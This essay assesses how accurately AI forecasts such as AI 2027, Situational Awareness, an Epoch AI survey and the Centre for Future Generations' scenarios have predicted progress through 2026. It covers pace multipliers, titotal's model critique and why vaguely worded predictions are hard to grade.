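The AI Futures Project first averaged within categories such as compute and then across them, which gave about 65 percent (58 to 66, depending on the type of average). Over the individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84. Much of the difference comes from compute, which supplied seven of the 15 predictions. The project prefers to average by category because it is less unsure how much compute there will be than what a given amount can achieve. That is a sensible reason, but the choice has a large effect on the dates. An event that the story places m months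 after April 2025 arrives after m divided by the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Where it comes from | Story's January 2027 arrives in | Story's December 2027 arrives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of the predictions | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of the predictions | May 2027 | June 2028 |

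The same 15 grades are therefore consistent with a takeoff that starts at any point in an 11-month range. The project also expects growth in compute and research staff to slow, and with that adjustment its takeoff runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The average of 65 percent obscures large differences between the predictions in *AI 2027*, whose multipliers ranged from 0.17 to more than 1. If events were following the scenario at a slower pace, the multipliers would be roughly equal. Revenue was ahead of the scenario and the speed-up of research was far behind it, which looks more like a different configuration, in which deployment advances faster than the automation of research.

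Part of the gap, however, comes from a revised starting point. The story was written before METR published its trial in which AI made experienced programmers slower, and its writers later lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speed-up in the story rises from 1.3 to 1.6. If the true figure rose from 1.1 to 1.35, it gained 0.25 instead of 0.3, which is 83 percent of the predicted pace. A grader who measures from the story's starting point sees a gain of only 0.05, or 17 percent. Second Thoughts first interpreted the 17 percent as meaning that the speed-up itself was only 17 percent of what the story had predicted, and corrected the post after Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo explained the figure. Kokotajlo thinks the project was being harsh on itself. The grade does reflect a real mistake, but the mistake was about 2025 and is little evidence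 about the speed of progress since.

The two grades for task length come from the same measurements. Task lengths grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the graph that the project shared in 2025, which contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the underlying model, chosen from the runs in which AI outperforms the best programmers by March 2027. The 0.66 figure is the fair grade for the forecast that readers saw, but the 1.04 figure is more useful for judging the model.

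### A new list in August

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent and used 75 percent for its own forecasts. At that pace, its Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60 percent.

The gradings that produced 65 and 75 percent used different lists of predictions, so nobody can tell how much of the rise is real unless someone grades both dates with the same list. The project dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and its compute predictions for late 2025, which had gone well. It also left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company for lack of data, and split the research speed-up into one figure for public models and another for internal ones. It had a reason for each change. If the rise were entirely real and both figures were averages since April 2025, events would have covered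 about six months of the scenario in the first nine months and 12 in the first 16. Their pace between January and July 2026 would then have been about 88 percent of the scenario's, a marked acceleration.

The largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. The project's staff wonder whether they chose the wrong measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* trusted the survey more, since forecasters mostly meet people who already care about AI. Kokotajlo agreed that a measure chosen in advance deserves more trust than an impression, but relayed a suggestion to drop the item because AI doesn't improve faster when more people know about it. Dropping it would have raised the multiplier. Grading public attention separately, as the reader proposed, seems better because public attention affects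 the politics of the story but not its dates.

The story's predictions without numbers were also less accurate. In its section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring chips. The AI Futures Project counts this as a miss. It also doubts that the leading American companies are as secure as OpenBrain is in the story.

### What one speed assumes

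A speed multiplier can describe events that unfold more slowly than the scenario predicted, but only if they happen in the predicted order. No single multiplier fits if China consolidates its AI projects only after coding is automated, or never consolidates them.

Assuming a slower pace also postpones every deadline. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the events of July 2026 are not due until December, so the project could have graded "China Wakes Up" as late instead of wrong. It didn't, but the method allows it. Scenario writers could prevent this by setting a date for each important event after which they will count the prediction as a failure, whatever the multiplier.

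An average score can also look good when a forecast's most important input is wrong. A comment on the AI Futures Project's February grading quotes Scott Alexander's assessment of Ajeya Cotra's older model of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but the forecast was far off because she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when the true rate was about 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the true one.

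The authors chose the measures, averages and grades themselves, and it is hard to be neutral about one's own best-known work. However, they published a spreadsheet with every prediction and its resolution, so outsiders can regrade the scenario, and some of their choices lowered its grades. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks resolved forecasts and independent validation of influential models. They want universities, civil society and governments to test these models, as happens in climate modelling and macroeconomics.

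Since August, the project's forecasts have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them clearer, because they no longer depend on a guess about politics, but also harder to refute. If governments restrict training in 2027 and the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by 2030, the forecast has not failed, because its condition was never met. A strict treaty would clearly break the condition, but a licensing rule that delays each new model by two months might not, so it would help if the forecasters said beforehand which measures count as a slowdown.

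### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model the AI 2027 project had released to show why 2027 was a plausible date. titotal examined the model's equations and code and left the story aside. Zvi writes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was of high quality.

titotal's main objection was to the assumption that each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the last. Under that assumption, task length becomes infinite after a fixed time, 45 months with the model's settings, wherever AI starts. A system that can only do nanosecond tasks gets there on the same day as one that can do hour-long tasks. titotal also showed that very different curves fit the measurements about equally well. One reached infinite task length by 2030, while another predicted tasks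 of a few months by then.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) agrees about the many curves but defends the accelerating one. It argues that an AI better than people at everything can do any task a person can, however long it takes, so its task length, measured in human time, is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster. The project also argues that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. It now thinks the 45 percent weight it gave acceleration was too low. But the argument from infinity shows that growth must eventually accelerate if such an AI is possible, not that the acceleration has already begun, which a date in 2027 depended on.

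titotal also ran the model backwards. A good model should roughly reproduce the past, but this one fitted poorly both the measured task lengths and plausible estimates of how much AI had already sped up research. The AI Futures Project traced much of this to a bug, and fixing it moved the median date by nine months. Once the bug was fixed, the accelerating curve matched past task lengths much better, and the steady one worse. The project calls this luck, because it hadn't tried running the model backwards before publication. Modellers can do this test at once, without waiting for events, so any numerical model behind a scenario ought to undergo it.

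The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After the corrections, including a few of the project's own, the median date in the simpler version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, or from 28 to 55 months after April 2025. The probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

Much of the remaining dispute is about how good a model has to be before people use it. titotal wants strong theory or a good fit to data before anyone bases life decisions on a model, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people can't avoid such decisions, since someone considering law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work. He also argues that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. Both want robust plans but disagree about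 how seriously to take very early dates. The corrections support titotal's criticism of the model, since errors large enough to double the wait are serious. They weaken *AI 2027* less as a scenario, because a scenario can be worth preparing for even if its probability is 30 percent or much lower.

### Right so far

Each step of *AI 2027* may be plausible while the whole scenario is not, since every added step makes it less likely. The gradings can't settle this, because the average grade can be high even if several steps fail. But fast progress would make many of the steps true together, so the whole scenario is more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. A commenter on *My AI Predictions for 2027* still expects the concrete details to be wrong, even if *AI 2027* is right that progress will be very fast.

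A related problem is that the early predictions in *AI 2027* can be graded but do little to distinguish between rival views of what comes later. A reader of Second Thoughts argues that the scenario combines two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterwards, and that success in the first is weak evidence for the second. The blog's author likewise argues that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a long, complicated transition hardly differ in their predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland expects useful evidence before then, but thinks it will take care to interpret. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project itself doubted that anyone would know by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

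### An essay and a survey

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027 and, soon afterwards, a US government project to build even stronger systems. A scorecard from mid-2026 gives verdicts on its eight main claims instead of measuring the speed of progress. It rates three as on track: the growth of effective compute, the rise in investment, and models that outperform college graduates at office work. It lists two as still open and two as too early to judge.

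The scorecard counts only one claim as wrong, that open models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. Even this verdict depends on what "fade" means. Aschenbrenner was right if it means that the very best models stay closed, but wrong if it means that rivals can't get anything close, since the AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models only about seven months behind the best American ones. The essay's advice to guard model weights as state secrets requires the second reading. The scorecard's most useful feature is that it states in advance what would change each verdict. The one on open models would change if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row. The essay would have been easier to grade if it had included such a threshold.

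A survey for 2025 began with well-defined questions. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and the social network X. Half of them expected machines that outdo people at every task by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
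| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

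The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and badly on revenue. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. OpenAI and Anthropic already had about $6.4 billion in revenue at the end of 2024, but tripling that figure would still have given only $19 billion.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. One reason is that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in real work. A year of benchmark results was therefore weak evidence of which group was right about the longer term.

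The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between probability and outcome, is (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, a risk for even well-defined questions when a company controls the measure.

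### The Centre's curves for 2025

The Centre for Future Generations' curves can help to show which of its scenarios the world resembles, although the Centre never meant them as predictions. At least one year of the curves can now be compared with actual events.

On RE-Bench, the slower scenarios gain 0.05 to 0.1 points a year, which puts them at 0.80 to 0.85 at the end of 2025. The faster ones reach 0.95 to 1.00, although the Centre's other figure for Take-off gives 1.21. The actual score was 1.13, higher than all of these except the 1.21. Progress in automating research thus looked more like Take-off than like Plateau or Big AI.

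The comparison is inexact. The score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have done better. Epoch AI also gives the best score of 2024 as 0.61, not 0.75, although both figures are for a version of Claude 3.5. Measured from 0.61, the gain in 2025 was 0.52, more than twice what the Centre's faster scenarios allow. The Centre's notes also give Plateau a gain of up to "0.5-1 units", presumably a slip for 0.05 to 0.1, since the printed figures would put the slowest scenario above Take-off.

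Training compute, by contrast, may have fallen short of even the Plateau scenario, in which the largest training run of 2025 uses at least 8 × 10^26 operations, up from 4.6 × 10^26 in 2024. The AI Futures Project's very uncertain guess is that no leading company used much more compute than the training run for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

So compute may have fallen below the slowest curve while research automation came close to the fastest, a combination that none of the five scenarios includes. The Centre for Future Generations had warned that capability and compute are not directly correlated, and that algorithms or a shift towards later stages of training could make them diverge. Its scenarios still rank in the same order on both measures. Readers would have prepared for Plateau if they tracked only compute, or for Take-off if they tracked only RE-Bench. The mismatch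 is visible because the Centre published both curves. A sixth scenario with modest training runs and fast research automation would now be worth writing.

### Numbers or dated events

These cases suggest that a clear definition does more than a number to make a claim gradable:

| Claim | Number | Date | Agreed measure | Could graders settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Mid-2025 | Yes | Yes, it failed |
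| *AI 2027*: speed-up of AI software research reaches 1.9 | Yes | End of 2026 | No | Only by estimate |
| *AI 2027*: China merges its AI projects | No | Mid-2026 | Nearly | Yes, it failed |
| Survey: OpenAI raises its weapons risk rating | No | End of 2025 | Yes | Yes, it happened |
| *Situational Awareness*: open models fade | No | No | No | Only after choosing a reading |

Graders had to rely on their own estimates to judge the predicted speed-up of research, even though the prediction included a number and a date. The project had little trouble calling the predicted merger of China's AI projects a miss, despite the lack of a number. When there is an agreed measure, a number also shows how far off the claim was. A score of 74.5 percent against a predicted 85 percent is more informative than a plain "no", and calculating a pace multiplier requires such figures.

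A number can also be ambiguous. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that its story had the leading company worth $2.5 trillion "by 2026". After a reader asked about the figure, Lifland rechecked and found $3 trillion for December 2026. A company worth $2.7 trillion that month would meet the first figure but not the second.

Vague wording caused more trouble in grading. In the story, companies update their models "frequently" in late 2025. The project graded this as correct, but one reader, who took it to mean retraining every day or week, gave it a B. The same section put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. That range was specific enough to check, and the project now thinks it was wrong because the leading companies were at most two months apart. For mid-2026, the story put the best Chinese models about six months behind. One version of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*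 puts the gap at about four months and another at about seven, and both call the prediction "basically right". If the story had stated a margin of error, readers could tell whether four months should count as correct.

Without definitions, a grader can give only a general impression of a scenario's accuracy. For example, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about AI, in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that a reader who didn't notice the publication date could take the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. That is high praise for a story about such a fast-moving subject, but Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, and another reader could call the same text mostly garbled without being wrong.

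### A plan that can't be wrong in the same way

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It looks much like its predecessor, but the project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

If the two governments had agreed on nothing by 2028, that would not show the plan was wrong, because the plan recommends an agreement rather than predicting one. A pace multiplier would make no sense either, because the plan's dates are targets. Critics can still ask whether the plan would work and whether it is feasible, since the project considers it plausible enough to aim for.

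One dispute about whether the plan would work concerns what drives AI progress. A reader objects that limits on data centres won't help if researchers publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI runs on modest hardware, and would restrict publication instead. Another reader replies that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so limits on compute would slow that progress too. The plan also includes measures to slow algorithmic progress directly. Evidence could help settle the dispute before any treaty exists, for example if developers who are short of chips kept improving their methods as fast as those with plenty.

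The forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 applies only if governments don't intervene. If they follow the plan, the forecast can't be tested.
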